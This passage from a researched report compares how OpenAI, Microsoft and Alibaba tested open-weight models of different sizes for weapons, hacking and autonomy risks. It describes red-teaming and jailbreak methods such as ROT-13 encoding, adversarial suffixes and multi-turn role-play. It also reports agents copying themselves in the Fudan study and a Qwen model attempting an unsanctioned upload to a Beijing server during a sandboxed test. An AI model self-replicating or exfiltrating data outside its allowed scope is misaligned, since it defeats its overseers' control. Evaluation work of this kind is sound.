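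The researchers warn against relying on such comparisons alone, because a series of small capability increases could eventually reach the High threshold. Google and Meta had both relied on the existence of other open models without publishing this warning.

For the 20b, the comparison would need to include other small models, since those are the alternatives for someone who wants to run a model on a laptop, out of sight of any cloud provider. DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 are far too big for the ordinary computers that can run the 20b. OpenAI published no biology comparison between the 20b and other small models.

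### Hacking

OpenAI used capture-the-flag challenges and a set of simulated networks. It had no human scores for these, but the researchers expected that a security professional could solve every network scenario and most of the challenges.

On the university-level challenges, o3 did best and the released 120b came second. OpenAI left the fine-tuned version out of that comparison because the set was no longer a fair test for it. On the professional-level challenges, which OpenAI had kept out of the training, the fine-tuned version scored three percentage points below o3. It scored slightly higher than the released 120b, but the difference was within the margin of error.

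Persistence would help an attacker more than the fine-tuning did. The researchers estimated how the success rate rises with repeated attempts, using the formula

success after *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^α)

where *p* is the chance of success on one attempt and α reflects how similar the attempts are. If α is 1, each attempt is independent. If it is lower, the model tends to repeat its mistakes and extra attempts add less. With an invented *p* of 0.10 and α of 0.5, for instance, 100 attempts are worth only 10 independent ones, and the chance of success is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. With α at 1 it would be almost certain.

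The researchers fitted this curve to the 120b's results and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. They thought this might be practical for a well-resourced attacker privately searching public code for flaws. On a live system, hundreds of failed attempts would probably attract attention.

The five simulated networks were harder. Four were of light difficulty and one, the online shop, was of medium difficulty. One of the light networks required the model to gain higher privileges on a small network, and another required it to take control of an isolated machine. No model solved any of the five unaided. According to the card, none succeeded even when OpenAI supplied a rough plan as a hint, but *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* puts every model at 0% "unless they were given hints", which implies that some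 succeeded with them.

OpenAI ran 30 trials for each evaluation. As with Meta's ransomware test, a model that fails every trial might still succeed occasionally. With 30 trials, its true success rate could still be almost 10% per attempt.

The 120b never refused these tasks, so removing refusals gained nothing, and it rarely found anything useful on the web. It mostly failed through mistakes such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools, and abandoning promising approaches too early. The limit was its general ability to work as an agent, and the 20b scored almost as well on SWE-bench Verified, a test of real software repairs (60.7% against 62.4%). The close scores make it likely that the 20b would have failed in the same scenarios, and hard to assume that it is a much weaker hacker.

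These findings describe models from 2025. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI rated its closed model Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. It judged that Astra, with suitable tools, could find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The weights of gpt-oss-120b have not changed since its release, but attackers can now use better tools and training methods than those OpenAI tried.

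### AI self-improvement

OpenAI did not simulate an attacker in this category, for two reasons given in the paper. The 120b was not close to High, and modest further training seemed unlikely to change that. OpenAI had already trained the model on many software engineering and research problems, so it expected an attacker to bring out little hidden ability. This argument is plausible, but OpenAI did not test it, although it did test the equivalent question for hacking and found that fine-tuning added little.

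The card has three tests:

1. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI used 477 of the tasks and found that all the models it compared performed similarly.
2. On reproducing code changes by OpenAI's employees, "the gpt-oss models" scored two points below o4-mini.
3. On PaperBench, the test of replicating AI papers, OpenAI used ten papers.

It concluded that "the gpt-oss models" showed no improvement on tasks relevant to self-improvement, and that o3 and o4-mini remained ahead on every test.

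The plural in "the gpt-oss models" suggests that OpenAI tested both sizes. So does the card's general statement that it describes both models, because the self-improvement section, unlike those on biology and hacking, has no heading limiting it to a fine-tuned version. But in the companion paper, the researchers use "gpt-oss" to mean only the 120b, and write that the self-improvement tests covered the released version and the version without refusals. "The gpt-oss models" could therefore mean two versions of the 120b, which fits better with OpenAI's statement that it ran the evaluations for all three categories on gpt-oss-120b.

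OpenAI presents most of the scores in bar charts, and the written findings beside them don't mention the 20b. The only clearly labelled 20b result on any of the three tests is its SWE-bench score, which OpenAI reports among the ordinary benchmarks and does not connect to any threshold. The 20b nearly tied the 120b on that test, which is informative because the 120b was well short of High. But replicating a research paper takes much longer than repairing a program, and the written findings include no 20b score for replication.

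The paper and the card also differ on what OpenAI tested. The paper lists five self-improvement benchmarks as part of the card, but the card doesn't include two of them: one on freelance software work and one based on OpenAI's interview questions for research engineers.

### What outside reviewers examined

OpenAI asked SecureBio, METR (a non-profit that evaluates AI models) and the AI researcher Daniel Kang to review its fine-tuning method before the release. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as most urgent. For example, it added training data on laboratory procedures and built TroubleshootingBench to have a test whose answers were not online.

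One of the urgent recommendations OpenAI rejected was a reviewer's request to estimate how much an open model could help attackers who combine models, by answering the questions that closed models refuse. OpenAI replied that it would learn little from the estimate because closed models already answered nearly all of its harmless stand-in questions. That is true of the tests it had, but it doesn't resolve the reviewer's concern.

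METR, which made 17 of the recommendations, published its own account. In it, METR mentions only gpt-oss-120b and does not discuss whether results for one size apply to another. METR calls its role "intentionally narrow". OpenAI would consider a recommendation only if it concerned better elicitation or further tests, was relevant to catastrophic risk, and could be carried out within 14 business days. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release it. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviewed the account before publication.

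Those rules might have allowed METR to recommend repeating the study on the 20b as a further test, but only if OpenAI could have finished it in time. METR's silence therefore doesn't mean it endorsed leaving the 20b out. Its task was to improve a study of the 120b, and the first results it saw came from o4-mini, which OpenAI had used to try out the method.

METR objected to how OpenAI drew its conclusion. OpenAI has not published the scores that would make a model High in biology. When METR pressed it, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" but did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. METR had paid particular attention to ProtocolQA because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts. That one test may therefore have been a major reason OpenAI rated models below High. Without the thresholds, outsiders cannot work out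 how far below High the 120b scored, or how much room for error that leaves in judging the 20b.

### How good is the case for leaving out the 20b?

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* focuses on "the more capable gpt-oss-120b" and calls it "gpt-oss" for simplicity. This explains the choice of model but is not a claim that the results also cover gpt-oss-20b, although many readers will take it as one. The shorthand adds to the confusion because the paper's conclusions are about "gpt-oss", which is also the name of the family.

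The unstated argument is that if the stronger 120b stays below High after malicious fine-tuning, the weaker 20b would too. The card supports this fairly well in biology. The 120b fell short on laboratory procedures, and the 20b scored lower on difficult science questions (71.5% against 80.1% on GPQA Diamond) and had much less factual knowledge. The gap between the models is less clear in hacking, but the 120b failed every unaided network scenario, which leaves a wide margin below High. The 20b was probably below High in both categories, and OpenAI could have said so briefly by citing its own benchmarks.

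The argument doesn't address who could misuse each model. OpenAI used 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips to train the 120b and almost ten times fewer to train the 20b. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that is about $4.2 million for the larger model and a little over $0.4 million for the smaller. An attacker with a seven-figure budget could spend more on altering the 20b than OpenAI spent on computing to train it, and attackers with much less money could still afford to fine-tune it extensively. The study measured how capable a rich attacker could make the 120b, which is a good upper limit for the 20b if the 20b is weaker at every relevant task. It doesn't estimate how many more people could do the same with the 20b.

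In the card, OpenAI repeats a position it had earlier given the US government, that a rigorous assessment of an open model should include testing the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify it. This standard does not depend on the model's size. OpenAI met it more fully for the 120b than Meta or Google had for Llama 3 and Gemma. It disclosed no such test for the 20b, which is smaller and cheaper to modify. Whether the Preparedness Framework required one depends on the framework's rules on scope.

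### Later open-weight releases

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in the same two sizes. These models, fine-tuned from the original gpt-oss models, read a written content policy and decide whether a text breaks it. This time OpenAI did address the untested sizes. It writes in *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) that it used no additional biological or cybersecurity data in training, and that its earlier worst-case study therefore "cross applies" to the new models.

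This is a reasonable extension for the larger model, because safeguard-120b is a fine-tuned version of the model in the study and its general knowledge barely changed. It averaged 80.9% on a knowledge test in 14 languages at the highest reasoning setting, compared with 81.3% for the original.

The extension to safeguard-20b is missing a step, because that model descends from gpt-oss-20b, which was not in the worst-case study. The absence of new biology data is a reason to think that safeguard-20b is no more dangerous than gpt-oss-20b, but OpenAI had published no worst-case result for gpt-oss-20b. The sentence is still the clearest sign of how OpenAI regards the smaller size. OpenAI apparently believed that the study of the 120b also covered the 20b, but did not say so in August.

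OpenAI again ran its refusal and jailbreak tests on both sizes of the safeguard model. Safeguard-20b resisted jailbreaks somewhat less well than gpt-oss-20b, scoring 91.6% against 96.0% on requests about non-violent crime. OpenAI does not recommend either safeguard model for chat, but tested them as chat models because anyone who downloads them can use them that way.

OpenAI's next open-weight model, Privacy Filter, came in one size and had a much narrower purpose. It finds names, addresses, passwords and other private details in text, and has 1.5 billion parameters, of which 50 million are active at a time (OpenAI, 2026). Its model card has no section on weapons, hacking or autonomy, and there is little reason to expect one, since the model labels words and cannot write an answer to a question. However, OpenAI built it from a small language model pre-trained in the same way as gpt-oss, and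 could easily have added a sentence explaining why no severe-risk test was necessary.

OpenAI's list of releases from July to early November 2026 includes GPT-6 Astra and several smaller GPT-6 models, but no open-weight model.

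## What do Microsoft's Phi documents report about dangerous capabilities?

Microsoft's published safety results for every size of Phi-3 and for Phi-4 measure how often the models give harmful answers. The technical reports on Phi-3, Phi-4 and the Phi-4 reasoning models contain no tests of how much a model could help with weapons, how well it can hack or how long it can work unaided. Microsoft therefore had no such results from a larger Phi model to extend to a smaller one, whereas Meta did this for Llama 3.2.

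Phi is a family of small models, and some releases came in only one size:

| Release | Sizes | Safety testing reported |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 (April 2024) | 3.8B mini, 7B small, 14B medium | Benchmarks and red teaming |
| Phi-3.5 (August 2024) | 3.8B mini, 4.2B Vision, 42B MoE | Benchmarks for all three; red teaming of Vision and MoE |
| Phi-4 (December 2024) | 14B | Benchmarks and two weeks of red teaming |
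| Phi-4-mini and Phi-4-multimodal (early 2025) | 3.8B and 5.6B | Benchmarks for both; red teaming of mini |
| Phi-4-reasoning and reasoning-plus (April 2025) | 14B | Benchmarks |
| Phi-4-reasoning-vision (March 2026) | 15B | Automated red teaming |

### The break-fix cycle

*Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (Haider, Perez-Becker and colleagues, 2024) explains how Microsoft trained the Phi-3 models to respond safely. Microsoft repeated a "break-fix" cycle of five stages:

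1. It collected safety examples, partly by editing public datasets and partly by writing new examples for problems found earlier.
2. It mixed these with ordinary training examples and fine-tuned the model on them.
3. It ran safety and quality benchmarks on several versions and chose the most promising.
4. It gave those versions to the AI Red Team, a group inside Microsoft that works independently of the people who train the models. The group tried to make them produce harmful content.
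5. It listed the weaknesses that the benchmarks and the red team had found, and used the list to begin the next round.

The red team played two kinds of user. As a "low-skilled adversary", it asked directly for harmful content, either in a single prompt or in a conversation of five or eight turns automated by GPT-4. As an "intermediate adversary", it disguised requests in simple codes such as ROT-13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, or added well-known jailbreaks. It also started with harmless requests and gradually moved to harmful ones. The red team did not fine-tune the model in either role.

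After several rounds of the cycle, the models produced 75% less harmful content on average. Microsoft cautions that the percentages of harmful answers behind this figure are higher than they would be in normal use, because the red team wrote the prompts to provoke such answers.

For this comparison, Microsoft also ran versions of the models from before safety training. These versions resemble what an attacker would have after removing a model's refusals, so they would have been suitable for testing dangerous capabilities. Microsoft reported how often they gave harmful answers, but not whether those answers were accurate enough to be useful.

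Microsoft describes the 75% as an average for "the Phi-3 models" and does not break it down by size. Its *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) says that the red team worked repeatedly on Phi-3-mini, and that the small, medium and MoE models then went through "the same red-teaming process" with identical datasets and slightly more samples. That could mean that the team attacked each model afresh, or that Microsoft mostly reused the training examples it had developed for Phi-3-mini. The report does not include Phi-3.5-mini among these models.

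The red team also tested Phi-3.5-MoE by hand in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. The model usually refused direct requests and resisted common jailbreaks, but the team could draw out violent content, hate speech and fake news in all four languages by using role-play over several turns. For Phi-3.5-mini, Microsoft reports only automated benchmarks in other languages.

### Refusals do not follow size

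In Microsoft's main benchmark, GPT-4 simulates a hostile user who tries over several turns to get a harmful answer from the model being tested, for instance by claiming to need it for research. GPT-4 then rates each answer from 0 (no harm) to 7 (severe harm). The "defect rate" is the share of answers at or above a chosen rating. Microsoft also used XSTest, a public set of 200 unsafe prompts that a model should refuse and 250 safe ones that it should answer.

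| | Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | Phi-3-small (7B) | Phi-3-medium (14B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.8 | 75.7 | 78.0 |
| Medical exam questions (MedQA) | 53.8 | 65.4 | 69.9 |
| Defect rate in jailbreak conversations | 12.3% | 10.7% | 11.1% |
| Unsafe XSTest prompts refused | 75.0% | 96.5% | 79.0% |
| Safe XSTest prompts refused | 23.2% | 26.4% | 12.4% |

The two knowledge scores rise steadily with model size, but the refusal scores do not. Phi-3-small refused far more unsafe prompts than Phi-3-mini or Phi-3-medium, and Phi-3-medium refused about as many as Phi-3-mini despite scoring much higher on medical knowledge. The last three rows alone therefore don't show which model is the most capable.

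These results are still useful to a company that wants to build a chatbot on Phi-3. Microsoft reports them by name for each model size, which Meta and Google did not do for most of their dangerous-capability tests.

### Phi-4 and Phi-4-mini

Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) reports repeating the simulated conversations with GPT-4o as both the hostile user and the judge. The jailbreak conversations covered seven topics, including child grooming, conspiracy theories, step-by-step illegal advice and violence against real people. Phi-4's defect rate in these conversations was 7.3%, lower than any Phi-3 model's. When asked to continue harmful text, Phi-4 had a defect rate of 3.6%, compared with 1.0% or less for the Phi-3 models. The comparison is rough because the Phi-3 figures are those Microsoft had published when GPT-4 was the judge.

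The AI Red Team then spent two weeks testing Phi-4. In the model card, Microsoft distinguishes an "average user scenario" of typical conversations from an "adversarial user scenario" with jailbreaks, coded prompts and multi-turn attacks. The team found several risky behaviours, which Microsoft addressed with more training. The team also judged that Phi-4 resisted the adversarial techniques well.

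One of those techniques was the adversarial suffix, a string of apparently meaningless text, found by automated search, that makes a model comply. The team generated suffixes on Phi-3-medium and found that they did not work on Phi-4. This is a weak test for an open-weight model, because the search uses a model's weights and an attacker could run it on Phi-4 directly. Microsoft acknowledges that Phi-4 needs red teaming across more scenarios and kinds of harm.

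Microsoft relied heavily on its earlier safety work for Phi-4-mini. The *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) calls the approach to text safety "almost identical" to that for Phi-3. In the model card, Microsoft describes testing "Phi-4 models" and refers readers to the Phi-3 safety paper for earlier red teaming. Microsoft also ran a new red-teaming exercise on Phi-4-mini in eight languages, covering hate speech and bias, violent crimes, specialised advice and election information. The team found that prompts drawing on a particular culture could still produce harmful content, and long conversations might get past the model's refusals.

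Phi-4-mini also supports function calling, and the red team found that the model sometimes invented function names or web addresses. This is a reliability problem and does not indicate what the model could do as a hacking agent.

In the technical report's tests, Phi-4-mini gave harmful answers 3.75% of the time in ordinary adversarial conversations, but only 1.25% of the time when Microsoft put known jailbreaks in front of the same prompts. The rate for Phi-4-multimodal fell from 4% to 2.25%. Microsoft infers that the models recognise jailbreaks and become more cautious. The models had the same knowledge in both runs, so the change can only reflect their willingness to use it, which is what these benchmarks measure.

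### Reasoning, images and computer use

Microsoft made Phi-4-reasoning by fine-tuning Phi-4 on more than 1.4 million prompts with worked answers from OpenAI's o3-mini. It then made Phi-4-reasoning-plus by training that model further on about 6,000 mathematics problems. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports that scores rose by over 50 percentage points on competition mathematics, over 25 on programming, and 30 to 60 on planning and algorithmic problems, which the training had not targeted.

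The safety testing did not expand to match. Abdin and colleagues tested Phi-4-reasoning with the same kind of simulated conversation and on recognising hate speech. It did slightly worse than Phi-4 in the simulated conversations. They describe no exercise by the AI Red Team. They also warn that language models judge long reasoning poorly, partly because the model being tested may restate a harmful question or explore hypothetical cases before answering.

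Microsoft's benchmark results offer some reassurance about weapons, although Microsoft does not present them that way, because the gains in biology and chemistry were smaller than those in mathematics and physics. The gains were large in planning and programming, which matter more for hacking and autonomous work.

Microsoft added tests for new input types, but they were of the same kind as before. For Phi-3.5-Vision, it added benchmarks that pair harmful requests with images. On one of these, VLGuard, the model scored 9.10 out of 10 for safe behaviour, compared with 4.66 for a version without safety training. Meta's image tests of Llama 3.2, by contrast, measured capability.

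Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B can also read a computer screen and choose where to click. *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report* (Aneja, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a foundation for agents that operate desktops, websites and phones. The model scored 88.2 on ScreenSpot-v2, a test of finding the right item on a screen, while Phi-4-multimodal scored 28.5. Finding items on a screen is only one of the skills an autonomous agent needs.

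The safety section does not cover this ability. Aneja and colleagues report automated red teaming for sexual, violent, hateful and self-harm content, as well as copyright and jailbreaks, with defect rates of 1.4% for text prompts and 4.5% for images. They write that the evaluation built on the practices used for Phi-4-reasoning. That reference leads to more refusal testing, as does the Phi-4-mini card's reference to the Phi-3 paper.

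### Where the documents touch on severe risks

A few passages mention hacking, violence or the skills of an autonomous agent. The wording of each shows what Microsoft measured:

| Document | Subject | Deciding words | What Microsoft measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* | Phishing and cybersecurity | "probed for harmful content" | Refusal |
| *Phi-3 Technical Report* | Solving captchas (Phi-3.5-Vision) | "fails to refrain from answering" | Refusal |
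| *Phi-4 Technical Report* | Illegal advice, violence against real people | "severity of harmfulness" | Refusal |
| Phi-4-mini card (Microsoft) | Violent crimes | "refusal to output undesirable outputs" | Refusal |
| Phi-4 card (Microsoft) | Malware | "may be possible" | Nothing; a warning to developers |
| Abdin and colleagues | Jailbreaks | "engagement and refusal" | Refusal |
| Aneja and colleagues | Operating a computer | "detecting and localizing interactive elements" | Capability, as a measure of usefulness |

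Microsoft's red team checked only whether Phi-3 would produce phishing content, so the phishing entry is not a cyber evaluation. Meta's phishing test checked whether the content would deceive anyone. "Violent crimes" could include requests about weapons, but the Phi-4-mini card does not list the prompts.

In the captcha entry, Microsoft treats the model's answer as a failure to refuse and attributes the problem partly to the model's skill at reading text in images. The answer is also a little evidence of capability, because a model that deciphers a captcha can get past a barrier websites use to keep out automated programs. Microsoft gives no success rate.

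### Did Microsoft think Phi was too small to test?

Microsoft does not make that argument in its reports on Phi-3, Phi-4 or the reasoning models. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* comes closest, stating that Phi-3 adds no meaningful risk because of "larger, advanced AI models and other open information". Google wrote something similar about Gemma 2 but referred specifically to open models, while Microsoft's wording could include closed ones. Microsoft does not name the models it has in mind or compare Phi-3 with any of them on a dangerous task.

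Where Microsoft discusses small size, it treats it as a weakness in factual knowledge. Phi-3-mini scored 64.0 on the trivia test TriviaQA, compared with 85.8 for GPT-3.5. Microsoft removed facts such as football results from the training data to leave more room for reasoning, and it suggests connecting the model to a search engine to make up for what it does not know. An attacker could do the same, so limited knowledge would not reliably make the model a poor guide to making a weapon, and Microsoft does not argue that it would.

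It would be harder to argue that Phi-4 is too small to be dangerous. The 14B model scored 56.1 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, ahead of Llama 3.3 70B (49.1) and GPT-4o (50.6), which Microsoft used to help train it. Its score is also above Meta's figure for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had tested for both weapons and hacking capabilities. Phi-4-reasoning-plus reached 69.3, not far below the 73.0 of DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Phi-4 still has far less factual knowledge than these larger models, so it may be less dangerous than its science scores suggest, but only a direct test could establish that.

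Microsoft may have examined more than it published. In the *Phi-4 Technical Report*, the researchers thank a member of the company's Deployment Safety Board for helping to evaluate the model's safety and security weaknesses, but they do not describe what the board reviewed. Whether Microsoft's policy for severe risks, the Frontier Governance Framework, calls for dangerous-capability tests depends on which models it covers.

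## What do Alibaba's Qwen documents report, and what have others tested?

Alibaba's technical reports on Qwen2, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 contain no results on weapons, hacking or autonomy for any model size. Their only safety results show how often the largest Qwen2 model gave harmful answers. In November 2026, Alibaba said that internal evaluations found no evidence that Qwen4-Max could help significantly with dangerous tasks, but it has not released that model's weights. Most of the public evidence about how Qwen models could help an attacker comes from other developers and researchers, who usually tested one large model.

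### The technical reports

Alibaba releases many model sizes at once. Qwen3 came in eight sizes, compared with three for Llama 3.1. A name such as Qwen3-30B-A3B means the model has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion of them at a time.

| Generation | Open-weight sizes | Refusal results | Dangerous-capability results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 (2024) | 0.5B, 1.5B, 7B, 57B, 72B | 72B only | None |
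| Qwen2.5 (2024) | 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B, 14B, 32B, 72B | None | None |
| Qwen3 (2025) | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B, 30B, 32B, 235B | None | None |

For the *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024), Alibaba collected prompts that tend to get past safety training, on topics including fraud, pornography and other illegal behaviour, and tested models on them in several languages. Qwen2-72B-Instruct gave fewer harmful answers than GPT-4 and far fewer than Mixtral-8x22B, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. Alibaba saw the most room for improvement on pornography, which it noted is hard even for people to classify.

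These figures measure refusal, as Microsoft's results for Phi do. Refusals did not rise steadily with model size in Phi-3, so Alibaba's 72B result does not reliably predict how the four smaller Qwen2 models respond.

The later reports contain less about safety. The Qwen2.5 report lists harmlessness among the criteria for the preference labels used in training, but it has no table of results showing how well the training worked. The Qwen3 report covers knowledge, mathematics, programming, tool use and languages. According to the report, Alibaba trained the six smaller models partly by distillation from the 32B and 235B models. Meta mentioned similar distillation when it applied the results of its weapons tests on larger Llama models to the 1B and 3B models. Alibaba could have made the same argument for the small Qwen3 models if it had published such a test of a large one.

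### Qwen3Guard

Alibaba's main separate safety release is Qwen3Guard, a set of filter models that label a user's prompt or a model's answer as safe, controversial or unsafe. It comes in three sizes (0.6B, 4B and 8B) and covers 119 languages and dialects, according to BestHub's *Inside Qwen’s Midnight Release*. One version, Guard-Stream, checks an answer piece by piece as the other model writes it.

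The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) measures how well the filters classify text. The main score is F1, which combines the share of harmful messages that a filter flags with the share of its flags that are correct. For example, if 100 messages are harmful and a filter flags 90 messages, 80 of them correctly, it has caught 80% of the harmful messages, 89% of its flags are correct, and its F1 is 0.84. Alibaba reports that the main version of Qwen3Guard scored best on 8 of 14 public English benchmarks.

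A high F1 means that the filter recognises a question about nerve agents. It doesn't measure whether Qwen3-235B or Qwen3-4B could answer the question correctly. The three sizes in the report are also sizes of the filter, not the chat model. Qwen3Guard is useful to a company that runs a public chatbot, but like Meta's Llama Guard, it does nothing against a person who runs the chat model without the filter.

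### The 2026 models

Qwen3.5 also came in many sizes. *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (2026), a study of how models describe themselves, used five of them, from 0.8B to 35B.

Alibaba kept its "Max" models closed until August 2026. Alibaba (2026) then announced Qwen3.8-Max, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, and promoted it for coding and long-running tasks. The company first offered the model through its own servers, and within a week released the weights along with those of a 27B model. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* notes that the downloadable version handles only text. Qwen3.8-Max has about 89 times as many parameters as the 27B model, a far wider gap than that between the two gpt-oss models.

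Alibaba released its top model, Qwen4-Max, on 16 November 2026, again without open weights. It did address dangerous capabilities for this model. Stan (2026) reports in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* that the company removed training data meant to improve attack skills and added safety training on CBRN risks. Alibaba also told Reuters about its internal evaluations, according to Radar Digital's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with 2.4 trillion parameters* (2026).

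Removing training data would matter most for an open-weight model because it is meant to limit what the model can do, but its effect is uncertain. Alibaba kept the data on finding and fixing software flaws, which could still help attackers because they have to find a flaw before exploiting it. Similar filtering of biology data for gpt-oss may have had little effect. The CBRN training may only make the model more likely to refuse.

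The closest Alibaba has come to reporting a dangerous-capability result is its statement to Reuters, relayed by Radar Digital, that nothing in its internal evaluations suggested the model would make people much more capable of doing dangerous things. The statement included no score, and neither did Google's finding that Gemma's CBRN knowledge was "low". The only figure in Radar Digital's account is from a test of whether the model writes secure code, on which the score rose from 8% for the previous model to 14.7%. Like Meta's insecure-code test for Llama, this test concerns the safety of programs people build with the model.

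On 4 December, Alibaba released Qwen4-35B-A3B, the first smaller open model of its generation. A compressed version runs on a single consumer graphics card, according to *阿里正式开源Qwen4-35B-A3B* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技. The model beat an earlier, widely used Qwen model on 10 of 12 core benchmarks. It also beat Qwen3.8-Flash, which has more than 100 billion parameters, on several tests of agent and professional work, including software engineering and medical reasoning.

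Qwen4-Max uses 71 billion parameters at a time and the new 35B model uses 3 billion, so a finding that Qwen4-Max gives little dangerous help would also be reassuring about the 35B, if Alibaba published the evidence. It is harder to assume that the changes to Qwen4-Max's training data apply to the 35B, because two models can share an architecture, as these do, and still learn from different data.

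### Possible reasons for the silence

Chinese developers often publish little about safety testing. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine of them, including Alibaba, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It could match a published safety result to a specific model for only 31 releases, or 3.6%, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which cites Reuters. It found no safety disclosure for 813. The remaining 13 had some disclosure but no result tied to a specific model. These figures cover safety tests of any kind, so the number of releases with dangerous-capability results can be no higher.

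Timing was also a problem, because results for 22 of the 31 came after people could already use the model.

Unpublished testing is the best-supported explanation. China Economic Review notes that the companies may have tested in private, and Alibaba's remarks about Qwen4-Max confirm that it ran internal evaluations on at least that model. The remarks don't show whether it did the same for Qwen3 or for any small model. A lack of interest in safety fits less well with Alibaba's statement in the *Qwen2 Technical Report* that building safe and responsible models is "crucial".

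Other large developers have similar gaps. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) placed Alibaba Cloud in a second tier with xAI, Z.ai, Meta and DeepSeek, well behind the top three companies, and found major gaps in this tier's risk assessment disclosures and safety frameworks.

### Tests by other developers

Several Qwen results come from a competitor testing Qwen models for comparison with its own. Meta's researchers included Qwen2 72B in their 2024 ransomware test of Llama 3. The Qwen model completed no high-risk challenge in 20 runs, which, as with the Llama models, does not rule out occasional success.

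OpenAI compared Qwen 3 Thinking with a fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b on biology tasks. The Qwen model scored about the same on the long-form questions and lower on troubleshooting laboratory procedures.

OpenAI gave only its own model a browser and extra training, which was a cautious way to judge how much gpt-oss would add to existing risk. The Qwen scores are therefore lower bounds, and malicious fine-tuning might have raised them.

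Meta's card for Muse Glimmer includes a virology score for Qwen3.6-27B, a model about as large as Glimmer. Which Qwen sizes such comparisons cover therefore depends on what the competitor is about to release, and a company launching a 30B model has little reason to test a 4B one.

### Tests by researchers and institutes

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* is more useful for comparing model sizes because it reports tests across the Qwen 2.5 family. The safety gap grew with size, which supports ranking the larger Qwen 2.5 models as more dangerous once their safeguards are removed. The method estimates knowledge, so it doesn't show whether any of the models could help a person in a laboratory or carry out an attack.

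To test autonomy, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University built agents on two open-weight models and told them to copy themselves. *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line* (2024) reports that the agent using Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct started a separate, working copy in 90% of trials, and the one using Llama 3.1 70B did so in 50%. In a follow-up the next year, the group found that 11 of 32 systems could copy themselves, including some built on models with only 14 billion parameters.

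These results differ sharply from Google's, in which Gemma 2 27B finished none of ten self-proliferation tasks. Much of the difference is probably due to the tasks. Google's included steps such as setting up a model on a cloud server and acquiring resources, while the Fudan agents had to copy files and start a program on a computer they already controlled. The Fudan study shows that being small didn't always stop a model from copying itself under those conditions. It doesn't show that a Qwen model could spread against resistance or pay for its own servers.

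The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory has published a broader assessment. According to the newsletter Import AI, it is about 100 pages long, covers roughly 20 Chinese and Western models, and reaches findings similar to those of Western laboratories. Such a survey helps users of a particular Qwen model only if it reports that model's results separately, because an overall finding can hide large differences between models.

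The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, published tests of 15 models from three companies in July 2025. According to the newsletter ChinAI, CAICT identified high risks but left most of the results anonymous, so someone choosing between Qwen sizes can't tell whether any of the results apply to those models.

| Tester | Qwen model | Subject | Result |
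|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues (Meta) | Qwen2 72B | Ransomware attack | No high-risk challenge completed |
| OpenAI | Qwen 3 Thinking | Biology | Level with fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b on one test, behind on another |
| Meta | Qwen3.6-27B | Virology | 33.7% |
| *The Safety Gap Toolkit* | Qwen 2.5, several sizes | Dangerous knowledge | Safety gap grew with size |
| Pan and colleagues (Fudan) | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Self-replication | Succeeded in 90% of trials |

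Other outside work on Qwen concerns behaviour. *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026) measured how often Qwen models that accept images gave harmful answers in different languages. Larger models were safer, but they improved more in widely used languages than in others. On requests where the danger lay mainly in the text, the gap between the two groups of languages also widened with each generation, from 3.8 points for Qwen2 to 12.7 for Qwen3. A refusal rate measured in English could therefore overstate how often a model refuses harmful requests in less widely used languages.

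Stan reports that in October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere said the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test in an isolated environment. The reported attempt is a reason for companies to restrict what an agent can reach, but a single action is little evidence of how capable the model is at long autonomous tasks.

### Why the exact version matters

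Alibaba has released "Thinking" versions of Qwen 3 at several sizes, so "Qwen 3 Thinking" could refer to more than one model. OpenAI most likely used the 235B, because it was looking for the strongest open rivals. A reader who applied the result to a 4B model of the same name would be badly misled.

Scores on *Encyclo-K* (2025), a general-knowledge benchmark, show how much can change without a change in size:

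| Model | Score with reasoning on | Score with reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (original) | 23.64 | 18.18 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | 33.45 | – |
| Qwen3-14B (original) | 30.79 | 17.98 |
| Qwen3-32B (original) | 37.28 | 27.81 |

On Encyclo-K, the later 4B model scored almost ten points higher than the original 4B and also scored higher than the original 14B. Both 4B models are casually called "Qwen3-4B", but someone who had tested only the first would have underestimated the second. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, the 14B lost more than 40% of its score and did no better than the 4B. Encyclo-K does not measure dangerous knowledge, but an outside test of weapons or hacking that omits the version and reasoning setting would also leave it unclear what its score describes.

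### What a test after release can still do

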